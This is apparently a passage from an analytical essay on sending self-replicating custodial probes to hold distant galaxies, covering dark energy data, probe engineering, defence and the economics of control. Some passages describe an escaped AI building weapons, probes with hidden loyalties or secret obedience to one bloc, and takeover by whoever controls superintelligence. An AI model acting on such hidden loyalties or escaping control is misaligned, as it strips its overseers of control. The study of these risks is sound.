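Loeb calculated in *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* that the image of a distant galaxy gradually freezes at the age the galaxy had when it crossed the horizon. A galaxy beyond the halfway distance crosses the horizon before even the fastest probe can land there, so telescopes on Earth would only ever show it as it was before the probes came.

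In seven-eighths of the galaxies that near-light-speed probes could hold, Bloc B can send the machines orders but will never learn whether they obeyed them or kept to their rules. Because it could not detect a violation and penalise it, any assurance has to come from inspecting the probes before launch. Sandberg and colleagues think that decisions made before launch could remain in force even after settlements lose contact, especially if the arrangement enforces itself. They also suggest that a civilisation that can't renegotiate its plan once it is under way should leave room for values other than its own. Bloc B would want that room written into the design.

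Contact is much easier with nearby galaxies. Ord expects neighbouring groups of galaxies to have time for hundreds of round trips by signal before the expansion isolates them, about 150 billion years from now. A joint body could supervise probes in the Virgo cluster, though slowly, for longer than the universe has existed. Parties that wanted verifiable custody could limit it to the nearer galaxies, but this would leave most of the reachable region open to whoever launched next.

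### Why owners have to be on site

Someone on Earth who owned a distant galaxy could not bring it home. Matter from beyond the halfway distance can never make the return journey. To bring matter back from within that distance, the owner would have to accelerate it to a large fraction of the speed of light and then stop it. The owner could send energy home as light instead, but light loses energy as space expands. If a probe travelled 5 billion light-years at nearly the speed of light and immediately began beaming power back, a receiver that caught the whole beam would collect only a little over half of the energy sent.

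So anyone who wants to use a distant galaxy has to use it there. Sandberg and colleagues observe that expanding beyond a supercluster gains little if value comes from sharing knowledge across a whole civilisation. Distance is no reason not to expand if value comes from the lives that people lead locally. In either case, Bloc B's share could not make people on Earth richer. It would give Bloc B the right to decide who lives in a galaxy and how, and someone or something there would have to carry out the decision.

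Bloc B's people may be unable to reach a galaxy that the joint body awards them. If the award comes after a delay T and they then set out at the same speed v as the probes, they can get no farther than (v/c)(R − cT). The galaxies that could be reached only by launching early all lie between that distance and (v/c)R, so the settlers can reach none of them. Faster ships could reach them, but if such ships exist by then, people could have waited for them and reached the same galaxies without sending custodians first.

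Only owners who can travel as a signal could use the galaxies rescued from the expansion. Such an owner might be a plan for a society or a digital mind, which the probes would build when the signal arrived. Bloc B would then depend on Bloc A's machines to build its representatives faithfully, and might never receive a report from them. This is a much larger concession than letting Bloc A guard the galaxies. Bloc B would not have to make it for galaxies that the probes hold only to keep a rival out, because settlers who left after the decision could still reach those.

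### If dark energy is not constant

Nearly all these figures depend on the future of dark energy. Physicists describe it by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and constant dark energy has w = −1. If some other constant value held and dark energy came to dominate the universe, the scale factor would grow as

a(t) ∝ t^(2 / (3(1 + w))).

*On horizons and the cosmic landscape* gives the test for whether galaxies are really being lost. In a universe that expands forever, an event horizon exists only if the integral of dt/a(t) from now on is finite. For the formula above, this happens when the exponent is greater than 1, which requires w to be below −1/3. Ord describes three outcomes.

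- With w between −1 and −1/3, the expansion goes on accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are ever in reach, much as with constant dark energy.
- With w above −1/3, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears.
- With w steadily below −1, the expansion would in the end tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, in what cosmologists call the Big Rip.

Small departures from w = −1 would change the totals more than the conclusions. With today's matter density and expansion rate, a steady w of −0.9 would increase R to about 19 billion light-years and bring 60% more galaxies into reach. A steady w of −1.1 would reduce R to about 14 billion light-years and leave a third fewer within reach. In both cases, the horizon would still shrink by one light-year this year, the fraction of galaxies lost per year would be 3/R, and the window for decisions would be (1 − v/c) × R/c. The delay at which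 a signal overtakes a probe depends on dark energy only over very large distances.

Loeb calculates that the limit would disappear only if dark energy fell significantly within about the next 50 billion years. The expansion would then give nobody a reason to hurry, and fear of a rival would be the only reason left to launch before agreeing. Reports and replies would always arrive eventually. A coasting probe would still cover only a finite distance, because its speed falls as space expands, so it would have to stop and accelerate again to go farther.

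The best current evidence on whether dark energy is constant combines three kinds of measurement. DESI maps a spacing of about 500 million light-years that sound waves in the early universe left in the distribution of galaxies. Other instruments measure the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the afterglow of the Big Bang. Astronomers also measure distances using type Ia supernovae, which are exploding stars of known brightness. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports how strongly each combination has rejected constant dark energy, in standard deviations (σ), as the data have improved.

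| Data | DESI's first release | DESI's second release (2025) | After supernova recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI and CMB | 2.6σ | 3.1σ | 3.1σ |
| with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| with Union supernovae | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.3σ |
| with Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.3σ |

If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery. The most striking result in the table, 4.2σ, fell by about 1σ when researchers corrected how they compared the brightness of supernovae seen through different instruments. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports that the results before and after the correction are consistent, so the correction weakened the signal without removing it. The strength of the signal also depends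 on the formula used for how w changes. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas on three supernova samples and got results from 2.1σ to 3.7σ.

The largest supernova sample so far leaves open whether dark energy changes over time. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Davis and Tucker (2026) merged two catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae and found a 3.3σ preference for changing dark energy. They found only a weak preference when they used a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for having extra adjustable numbers.

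Their best fit also shows how little we can infer about the future from the data. It uses the common formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), with w₀ at about −0.86 and wₐ at about −0.60. If the formula kept holding, w would rise past −1/3 in roughly 10 billion years, when space had stretched to 1.9 times its present size. Dark energy would then fade away, and there would be no event horizon. But the formula is a straight line fitted to the past, and nobody has shown that it holds for the future. As Bamonti cautions, the expansion data cannot identify the physical process behind the change, and two theories that give the same past expansion can predict completely different expansion over the next 50 billion years.

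More data are coming from Euclid, a European Space Agency space telescope. In November 2026 the agency published its first large batch, which covers more than a billion objects (ESA, *Euclid lays the foundation for its best-ever 3D map of the Universe*). The batch does not include the galaxy catalogues and other products that cosmologists need to study dark energy. The cosmology blogger telescoper (2026) expects no official results on dark energy until mid-2027 at the earliest (*Euclid DR1-Foundation*).

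## What custodial probes would need to build and defend

Whatever dark energy turns out to be, a galaxy stays available to its future owners only if a probe reaches it, stops there and can keep rivals out. In theory, getting there takes surprisingly few resources. Keeping rivals out might take a few grams of idle machinery or an industry around every star, depending on who else is coming and how early the custodian finds out.

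### Reaching a galaxy and stopping

Armstrong and Sandberg use the acorn as a guide to how small a self-copying machine could be. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and they allow 30 grams for a replicator that lands on an asteroid, mines it and carries an AI to run the work. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on much more cautious assumptions. His machine would need 500 years to copy itself.

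A probe consists of the replicator and the rocket that stops it. A fixed launcher near the Sun, such as a long row of electromagnets, supplies the speed, so the rocket only has to brake. The relativistic rocket equation then gives the weight at launch:

launch mass = replicator mass × e^(artanh(v/c) / u)

Here v is the probe's speed, u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and artanh is a function that grows without limit as v approaches c. Exhaust speed greatly affects the launch mass because it is in the exponent. To stop 30 grams from 0.8c, a fusion engine (u = 0.084) needs a launch mass of nearly 14 tonnes, while a fission engine (u = 0.04) needs 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each engine to a speed it can manage.

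| Braking engine | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. The last column assumes that a swarm of collectors around the Sun turns a third of its light into power for a launcher that is 50% efficient. Machines would take Mercury apart to build the swarm. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next, dismantling the planet in 31 years. With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, the same launches would use about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's power.

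Armstrong and Sandberg consider the engines and the dust the weakest points of their design. If a fission engine extracted half as much energy from its fuel as they assume, the probe would weigh about 9,500 tonnes instead of 35. Launching the whole fleet would still take less than a week of the swarm's power.

Dust is a bigger problem. At 0.99c, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade, which is the most they expect a probe to survive. They pack the probe into a cross-section of one square centimetre and calculate how many to launch for an average of one to arrive:

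number of probes = e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies this gives 31, which they round up to 40 "to guarantee that one arrives". It guarantees nothing of the sort. If each probe has one chance in 31, all 40 fail about 27% of the time. A builder who wanted a 99% chance of holding the farthest galaxies would need about 140 probes for each.

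They also warn that ten times as much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group at all. By their own formula, though, reaching a galaxy a billion light-years away through that much dust would take about 13 probes, while reaching the farthest would take more than 700 trillion.

In his 2018 study, Sandberg noted evidence that interstellar space contains more large grains than astronomers had thought. He also found that heating limits a probe's speed, because gas strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons. At the density of gas inside a galaxy, a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, while a rod a metre long and a centimetre wide could go up to about 0.99995c. The limit is higher between galaxies, where the gas is much thinner. But probes fast enough to outrun the result of a million-year debate would have to travel at about 0.99994c, which is close to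 the rod's limit while leaving the Milky Way.

These calculations concern what physics allows. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually copy anything nature can do and automate any task they can perform. They accept that it is far harder to say when or how someone would build such a machine. Unlike an acorn, a custodian must also stay in working order for millions or billions of years without changing its purpose.

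### Four levels of activity on site

A replicator can stop after landing, or it can keep building until it has used up the planets. Between those extremes, a custodian has to balance protecting the system against leaving its resources unused.

| Level | What it protects | What it rules out later | What power it gives the custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant seed | The chance to build there later | Almost nothing | A head start over later arrivals |
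| Seed with sensors and spares | The same chance, against accidents and rivals that it detects in time | Very little | The only close view of the galaxy |
| Presence in every star system | Landing sites, against small intruders | Settlement without the custodian's consent | A veto over every newcomer |
| Full industrial build-up | The galaxy, against a large attack | Untouched planets, and perhaps stars to live under | Nearly everything an owner has |

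A dormant seed is a replicator on an asteroid, switched off except for a clock. It leaves the galaxy unchanged, which suits Bloc B. But it could not detect a rival landing around the next star, and with no receiver running, it could not receive the joint body's decision either. Its only advantage is that it is already there, so if it switches on at a set date, it can start building millions of years before anything launched on that date could arrive.

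Sensors and spares remove the worst of these weaknesses. Suppose that a seed has one chance in 10,000 of breaking down in any thousand years. A single seed then has about a 37% chance of lasting 10 million years. Now suppose that ten copies in different star systems check each other every thousand years and replace any that have failed. They would all be lost only if all ten broke down in the same thousand years, and the chance of that in any given thousand years is one in 10⁴⁰. This figure assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't apply to a bug that all ten share.

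The third level needs little material. At 30 grams each, replicators for 100 billion stars would weigh 3 million tonnes, about as much as an asteroid 140 metres wide. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that replicators could reach nearly every star in a galaxy within two or three generations of copying. The argument for being everywhere is that a hostile newcomer could otherwise grow unobserved. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* makes this argument about space near Earth. If friendly AIs stay at home because nobody authorised them to settle space, an escaped AI could use the resources there to build weapons.

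Every extra copy is also another machine that could go wrong. If one probe in a billion began to multiply without restraint, a galaxy would contain a hundred of them. The other probes would have to be strong enough to stop them, so the custodian would need to be closer to the fourth level.

Full build-up means dismantling planets to build energy collectors, as with Mercury, and using the power to run telescopes, lasers and factories. It gives the best protection but also does the most damage, because beneficiaries who wanted the planets intact could no longer have them. The custodian would also control all the energy they needed to live in the system.

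The nearest published idea to custody at any of these levels is Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probes". A dominant group that feared an escape by one of its factions could send probes to most of the universe first, and these could stay hidden and prevent unauthorised changes. The group might do this without wanting to use the galaxies. But no joint body would run the probes, and the dominant group alone would decide what counts as unauthorised.

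### Whether the defender would win

How much a custodian needs to build depends on whether galaxies are easy to defend. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) concludes that in a war between neighbouring galaxies whose civilisations have both reached the limits of technology, the attacker would need far more resources than the defender. Rob Wiblin, who presented the argument for 80,000 Hours in 2026, infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that a land grab lasting a few million years would fix how the universe is divided. If he is right, Bloc B has to worry more about the first landing than about any later battle.

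Of the three weapons Millidge considers, the most frightening is a laser fired from another galaxy, because the beam would arrive as soon as the light that would reveal it. He thinks an array of emitters thousands of kilometres wide could focus the beam on a spot a few hundred kilometres across.

Diffraction, the spreading of light after it leaves an opening, rules that out. The radius of the spot is

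r = 1.22 λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the emitter, or aperture. The table gives the result for light of one micrometre, just beyond visible red, over the 2.5 million light-years to a galaxy like Andromeda. The last column assumes that the beam carries the Sun's entire output.

| Aperture | Radius of the spot | Strength at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 190 times the Earth–Sun distance | A ten-thousandth of sunlight on Earth |
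| 1,000 km | 29 million km | About 100 times sunlight on Earth |
| 96 million km | 300 km | A trillion times sunlight on Earth |

So Millidge's spot needs an aperture nearly two-thirds as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. He applies the same optics correctly to telescopes a few paragraphs later, saying that an instrument would have to be 100 times as wide as that distance to see one-kilometre details in Andromeda. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of his essay, makes diffraction its main objection, but the aperture it calls for is at least 1,000 times as wide as its own formula gives.

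The error matters less to an attacker who controls a galaxy. With the 10³⁵ watts that Millidge assumes, even apertures one kilometre wide would light a region larger than the Solar System at about 28,000 times the intensity of sunlight on Earth, enough to melt iron. But custody is meant for the period before anyone controls a galaxy. A rival with one star and a 1,000-kilometre aperture could heat an asteroid in Andromeda to about 600°C if it knew which asteroid to target, but a 30-gram seed would leave little evidence of its location.

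Millidge's second weapon is a projectile that travels at nearly the speed of light and can steer as it approaches. Because space is almost empty, the defender only has to push it slightly off course rather than destroy it. According to the critique, deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, roughly a sixth of the energy the world uses in a year. But the attacker would have used about 10²⁶ joules to launch it at 0.9c, a million times as much. Steering makes the defender's task harder, because a projectile one light-hour away may have moved before the defender's beam arrives. A swarm of small projectiles would make the task harder still.

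Millidge thinks an invading fleet's main weakness is that it has to slow down. Its engines would point at the defenders and shine for thousands of years, and it would arrive without supplies to face an established industry. This argument is persuasive for a fleet but much less so for a small seed probe. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe weighs five kilograms, and they think an observer would be lucky to notice it braking. They estimate that taking galaxies secretly would be only slightly harder than taking them openly.

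Millidge answers that a prepared defender would track almost every unusual object entering its galaxy and destroy any replicator that got through. The defender's advantage therefore depends on enormous preparation, including telescopes and lasers throughout the galaxy, hidden reserves and sensor posts far outside it. The first three levels of custody have nothing like this. Millidge also acknowledges that civilisations that bunch around fixed targets can suffer terrible losses in a first strike, and that attack and defence are much more evenly matched within a single galaxy. The critique adds that he assumes two equally advanced sides, when sides are normally unequal.

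His best defence is also a poor way to look after someone else's property. The defender would draw the hydrogen out of its stars and scatter it among billions of mobile habitats, so that an enemy has no predictable targets. A custodian that did this would remove suns that some beneficiaries wanted to live under. Sandberg's study of races assumes that nobody can take claimed resources by force, partly because a defender could destroy them, so that the invader would spend resources and gain nothing. An owner can make that threat, but a custodian that carried it out would destroy the property it was meant to preserve.

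If a fully built-up galaxy is as hard to take as Millidge thinks, its rightful owners could not take it from the custodian either.

Closer to home, the attacker may have the advantage. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that conflict in space favours the side that seizes the initiative, and that defence there consists of immediate counterattack. He is writing about present-day military strategy, and he thinks deterrence and arms control could reduce the temptation to strike first. Bloc A's launcher would be a large, fixed target in the same Solar System as Bloc B. The project might therefore be most vulnerable before the first probe leaves, when an attack could also start a war on Earth.

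### How much warning a seed would have

A custodian could avoid most of this if it had time to prepare after a rival set out. When a rival launches a probe from D light-years away at a fraction v of the speed of light, the light from the launch arrives after D years and the probe after D/v years. The warning is the difference:

warning = D(1/v − 1).

| Launch site | Rival at 0.9c | Rival at 0.99c | Rival at 0.999c |
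|---|---|---|---|
| Another large galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| A small neighbouring galaxy, 100,000 light-years away | 11,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| The same galaxy, 1,000 light-years away | 111 years | 10 years | 1 year |

(Millidge gives 250,000 years for the first case. That is the distance in light-years that the projectile still has to travel when the light arrives.)

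With 25,000 years of warning, a seed could reasonably stay unarmed until it saw something coming. Even Freitas's slow replicator could double 50 times in that period. If the object were approaching at 0.999c, the replicator would have time to double only five times, which makes 32 machines.

The warning time has to cover the defenders' travel as well as their construction. A seed that sent out defenders at 0.9c when it saw the intruder's launch could reach stars up to about 22,000 light-years away before the intruder landed. That is less than half the radius of a galaxy like the Milky Way, so one seed could not protect the whole galaxy. About ten seeds spread across the disc could, if the disc faced the rival. An edge-on disc would need perhaps twice as many, because a seed farther from the rival than the landing site sees the launch later. The second level of custody might therefore be enough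 against a rival from another galaxy.

The figures in the lower rows show how a rival could get around this. It could first settle a small galaxy near the target, or an unguarded star inside it, and launch again from there. Sandberg recommends such staging posts for ordinary expansion. The custodians of one galaxy would therefore have to keep some watch on its neighbours.

The calculation also assumes that the launch is visible. Armstrong and Sandberg's launcher wastes as much energy as it puts into the probe. If all the waste from launching one five-kilogram probe escaped as light with a wavelength of one micrometre, a telescope in Andromeda with 500 square kilometres of mirror would catch about one photon. The same telescope would collect about 140 million photons from the Sun in one second. Launching forty probes, the number Armstrong and Sandberg assign to one galaxy, would add only a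 few dozen photons. A collector swarm around the Sun would be easier to see, because it turns visible light into infrared, but observers would learn only that someone had the means to launch. Millidge also expects that an attacker could hide launches among the rest of its industry.

If the seed cannot see launches, its first chance to detect an intruder is on the approach. A sensor 10,000 light-years outside the galaxy would give a century's warning of a probe travelling at 0.99c, assuming it could spot an object with a cross-section of one square centimetre. Freitas's machine takes longer than that to make its first copy, so the custodian would have to be armed before the warning came. If it missed the approach, it would learn of the intruder only when the first swarm of collectors appeared around some distant star. It would then face a war inside the galaxy, where Millidge gives the defender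 only a slight advantage.

There is a simpler solution when the rival is also from Earth. Inspectors in the Solar System could watch for launches and send a radio alarm, which would reach Andromeda at the same time as light from the launch. The seed would then need only a receiver. If the inspectors saw a rival preparing to launch, they could send the alarm even earlier. But a false alarm would also arm every custodian, so if Bloc A alone ran the inspections, it could turn ten sleeping seeds into a garrison whenever it liked. The alarm would therefore need the same joint control as any other order. It would also give no warning of a rival that launched from somewhere the inspectors could not watch.

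The choice of level therefore depends on how well anyone could hide a small launch, which engineers have not settled. A cautious builder will want to assume the worst and arm the custodians from the start. Bloc B could not easily tell that caution from a plan to keep the galaxies.

### What racing would waste

If nobody holds a galaxy in advance, settlers have a reason to get there first at almost any cost. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out where this leads. In his model, settlers land at a star, build up resources, and send out "seeds" to farther stars. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each belongs to the first arrival. Leaving out some detail, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

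G = R / (C × A).

R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered when it launches its seeds, C is the amount needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

If colonies at the leading edge founded more than one successor each, some could leave a little earlier with fewer seeds and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and the others would have to copy them or fall behind. This continues until G equals 1 at the edge, where everything a colony gathers goes into replacing itself once. Hanson expects tremendous growth at each star and tremendous losses between stars. He also finds that making seeds more durable helps more than making more of them. A million seeds that can travel twice as far through the dust are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, because halving the danger takes the square root of the odds against surviving,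 which reduces them from a trillion to one to a million to one.

He compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers at the frontier would take whatever gives quick growth, such as asteroids close to a star, and ignore resources that pay off slowly. Most starlight and stellar mass might go unused. The damage could therefore be smaller than the phrase "burning the commons" suggests, but beneficiaries would inherit a galaxy that had lost its most easily used materials and was already occupied by whoever cared most about moving on.

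Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that this selection would have time to work. Selection needs many generations of colonies, each a little quicker to expand than the last. In their plan, probes fly straight to distant galaxies and then straight to the stars there, so any colony is at most two steps from home.

A race in a single jump could still be wasteful. Sandberg calculates that if a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, with perfect efficiency, the speed is

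v = c √(1 − f²).

Spending half on energy gives 0.87c, 90% gives 0.995c and 99% gives 0.99995c. Going from 90% to 99% leaves a tenth as many probes and gets them to Andromeda about 12,000 years sooner, on a journey of 2.5 million years. When both sides reach the speed at which dust and heat destroy their craft, neither can win by spending more. Sandberg thinks they might then launch unreliable probes and hope the other side's fail.

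Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagined two neighbouring civilisations to ask how much advantage such ruthlessness gives. The Eudaimonians fill their stars with happy people, while the Locusts care only about expanding. Suppose that both turn 1% of their resources into probes, that the Locusts burn everything else as fuel, and that the Eudaimonians keep half of their resources to live on. Sandberg's formula suggests that the Locusts would win a race over 2.5 million light-years by about 375 years. That lead is only 0.015%, but it would get them the whole galaxy if the first to land can keep it.

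A custodian already in place would supply the property rights that Hanson's model lacks and make those 375 years worthless, which is the best economic argument for custody. But the custodian must get there before the racers. Hanson pointed out on a mailing list in March 1998 that if settlers slip ahead of the frontier, the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Custody would therefore have to start with its own fast launch, and the builder might waste less fuel than a crowd of racers only because nobody else was ready to compete.

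### Other civilisations

Besides Bloc B, custodial probes could face rivals from other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards to estimate how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. They found about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 0.99c. We have seen no such probes.

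If arrivals came at a steady rate, a billion years without one would make it 95% likely that the rate was below three per billion years. The chance of an arrival would then be less than one in 300 over a million years, and less than one in 3 million over a century of custody. Wiblin reasons in a similar way about the risk to Earth in the next thousand years, and Millidge treats the survival of life here as evidence against hostile neighbours. But if aliens had taken the Solar System long ago, there might be no humans to notice, which weakens all of this evidence. Armstrong and Sandberg also allow that hidden probes may already be here. The past may be a poor guide if civilisations are becoming more common as the universe ages.

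A custodian of Andromeda or its neighbours needs little extra defence against aliens, because the joint body would probably have decided long before they came. But if a builder sends probes to 4 billion galaxies, about 12 million of those galaxies would receive an alien visitor in any million years at the upper end of that estimate, though a single expanding civilisation might account for most of them.

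A visible expansion would give plenty of warning. If aliens set out at 0.99c from a galaxy 100 million light-years away, their launch would be visible about a million years before they arrived, although their probes may be as hard to see as human ones. Nobody in the Solar System could send an alarm about them, so the seeds would have to watch for them. Only full build-up would stand much chance against a civilisation that already controlled galaxies.

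Yet aliens would have as good a claim to an empty galaxy as anyone on Earth, and they would not have agreed to the trust. Armstrong and Sandberg note that what one civilisation thinks a reasonable precaution will look like aggression to another. The builders would have to decide before launch whether a custodian should resist, share or withdraw, because in most of the galaxies it reached it could never ask them and receive an answer. Bloc B might sensibly prefer a custodian weak enough for its own settlers to remove, and accept that such a custodian would lose some galaxies to aliens.

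## Why whoever launches the probes may end up in control

Bloc B's main protection against a custodian strong enough to hold a galaxy is the rules the custodian follows, but nobody can write rules for everything a machine might meet over millions of years. Economists who have studied contracts with such gaps conclude that whoever gets to fill the gaps is in effect the owner, whatever the contract calls them.

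### Ownership as the right to fill the gaps

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) wanted to explain why a firm would buy another firm when it could sign a contract with it instead. In their simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract has no provision for a second run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether it happens. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide any use of a thing that a contract has not explicitly given to someone else a residual right of control, and they define ownership as holding these rights.

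When many decisions might matter, it is cheaper to buy general control than to list them all in a contract. Suppose a power station burns coal from the mine next door. The coal might contain any of a large number of impurities, and the two firms cannot describe them all in advance. If the problem turns out to be ash and the station owns the mine, the station can order the miners to dig somewhere else. If the mine owns the station, it can make the station modify its boiler. A contract could give the station the right to choose where the miners dig, but that is only one of the many decisions that might matter.

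Custody rules would have the same gaps. The blocs might agree that a probe may use only what it needs to survive and stand guard, but the probe might then find microbes on the only asteroid with the metals it needs. Or the joint body might split in two, with each half sending a properly authorised order. In another galaxy, the AI on board will usually have to decide what the probe does next, so the residual right belongs to whoever shaped its judgement.

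Distance makes the problem worse than it is for the printer. Grossman and Hart assume that once the unforeseen case arises, the two sides can renegotiate at no cost. The publisher pays the printer, the books appear, and ownership affects only how they share the profit. But a new agreement can't reach a probe millions of light-years away in time to change what it does.

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) define ownership more narrowly, as only the right to exclude other people from an asset. By this definition, a custodian that can bar everyone from a galaxy already owns it, or Bloc A does if the custodian obeys Bloc A. Hart and Moore also show how control over an asset gives control over people. Workers who will need a machine tomorrow act partly in the interest of whoever could lock them out of it. Similarly, a country that hopes to receive a galaxy in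 a century has a reason to side with Bloc A in today's trade disputes.

Bloc A might offer Bloc B half of the proceeds while keeping control. Hart and Moore point out that control and income are separate rights, and that a firm can get a share of another's profits by contract if that is all it wants. Such a contract would not help Bloc B, because a distant galaxy can send almost nothing home.

This theory is about firms and applies only loosely to blocs. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, argues that the Hart–Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. A bloc is even less like an individual than a firm is. If "Bloc A" controls the probes, actual control may lie with a minister, a company or a few engineers, who could shut out Bloc A's own citizens along with Bloc B. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence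 Explosion*, list a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as one danger of rapid AI progress.

### Six routes from building to control

| Step | Route | What the builder gains | What Bloc B can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writing the rules | The choice of default rule and of every vague word | The text |
| Design and training | Choosing the AI | The judgement that fills the gaps | How the AI behaves in tests |
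| Testing | Knowing the flaws | A way in that others may not know about | The flaws it finds for itself |
| Before launch | Keeping the command keys | The power to send valid orders alone | Possibly nothing, ever |
| Launch | Launching first | Possession while others are still negotiating | The launch, if inspectors can detect it |
| From construction onwards | Owning the only launch industry | The only means to repair, replace or overwhelm the custodians | The industry itself |

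Bloc A could gain control by most of these routes without cheating. For example, its lawyers might draft a default rule that returns each galaxy to "the launching authority" if no instruction arrives. That rule would give Bloc A the galaxies whenever the joint body failed to agree, though it could look like a technical detail.

Even without a hidden loyalty, an AI that Bloc A's engineers train to be reasonable will probably fill gaps in the rules as they would. Forethought suggests building the enforcers to several very different designs that all apply the same code, but warns that each extra design adds another chance of a flaw. If each of ten independent designs has a 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is nearly 10%. But if each design guards a tenth of the galaxies, the expected loss is still 1% of the galaxies, provided that a faulty probe cannot spread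 into those guarded by other designs. Bloc B could supply some of the designs, although building the probes jointly has its own difficulties.

The people who build a machine learn its weaknesses and cannot unlearn them. Even if the engineers are honest, their records will still exist when another government comes to power in fifty years.

Bloc A might also ask to keep a spare command key for emergencies. Grossman and Hart explain why a promise to use it only in emergencies is weak. An owner cannot commit to intervening selectively, because residual powers are by definition the ones that nobody could specify in advance, and nobody can list every emergency. The blocs could split the key so that neither can use it alone. Hart and Moore argue against such splits in business. If a yacht's chef owns the galley and its skipper owns the hull, each can hold up the other because neither part is useful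 alone. Hart and Moore conclude that one person should own both, but in custody the blocs would split the key so that each could hold up the other.

The launch industry would still matter after the probes had left. If the fleet had a fault that could not be fixed by radio, only Bloc A could send replacements, and it could set its own terms.

Filling every gap in the rules would not be enough either. A rule that a probe may mine only one asteroid is clear, but a builder could still ignore it in a galaxy from which no report will ever return.

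### How the fallback decides the shares

The builder can gain from its position even if it never breaks a rule. Grossman and Hart assume that two negotiating parties split evenly whatever they gain by agreeing, which is the solution the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. Suppose that the reachable galaxies are worth 100 to the two blocs together if they agree. If talks fail, A keeps a and B keeps b. Then

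A's share = a + ½(100 − a − b).

Suppose space is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, Bloc A's probes would secure 60 for it, conflict would waste the other 40, and Bloc B would get nothing. A deal saves the 40, which the blocs split evenly, so A gets 80 and B gets 20. If a neutral custodian kept everything when talks failed, neither bloc would have anything to fall back on, and they would split the whole 100 evenly.

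| What happens if talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | Agreed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probes obey A, and conflict wastes the rest | 60 | 0 | 80 to 20 |
| The same, but B can hold some galaxies itself | 60 | 20 | 70 to 30 |
| The custodian has an even chance of secretly obeying A | 30 | 0 | 65 to 35 |
| A neutral custodian keeps everything | 0 | 0 | 50 to 50 |

Grossman and Hart stress that talks never fail in their model, but the prospect of failure changes how people behave. Bloc B could willingly sign a treaty for 20%, Bloc A could honour it in full, and the probes would still have decided the result. The third row is more worrying for supporters of custody. If both sides suspect that the custodian might obey Bloc A, Bloc A gains 15 points even if the custodian is honest.

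The even split is an assumption. If Bloc A were a tougher negotiator and took two-thirds of every gain, it would get about 87 with its own probes and 67 with a neutral custodian. The fallback would still be worth 20 points. Neutral custody therefore removes the builder's advantage but does not make the result fair. If Bloc B had ten times as many people, it might reasonably object to getting only half. A neutral custodian that kept holding everything would also favour whichever side is better able to wait.

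### Why a promise to hand over later is weak

To avoid all this, Bloc A could promise to hand over whatever the joint body awards, but such promises fail even between parties who understand each other perfectly. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), using the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can rely on a truce, because each would most like to shoot the other in the back and there is no sheriff. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing cheats, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't punish the one who broke the truce.

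Fearon then considers a state, A, that is about to become much stronger than its rival. Its promise not to exploit its new strength is worth little, because once it has the strength, nothing obliges it to keep the promise. The rival may do better to attack first. In his model this happens when

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and later, and C is what a war would cost the rival, relative to the value of everything in dispute for one period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the next period matters compared with this one.

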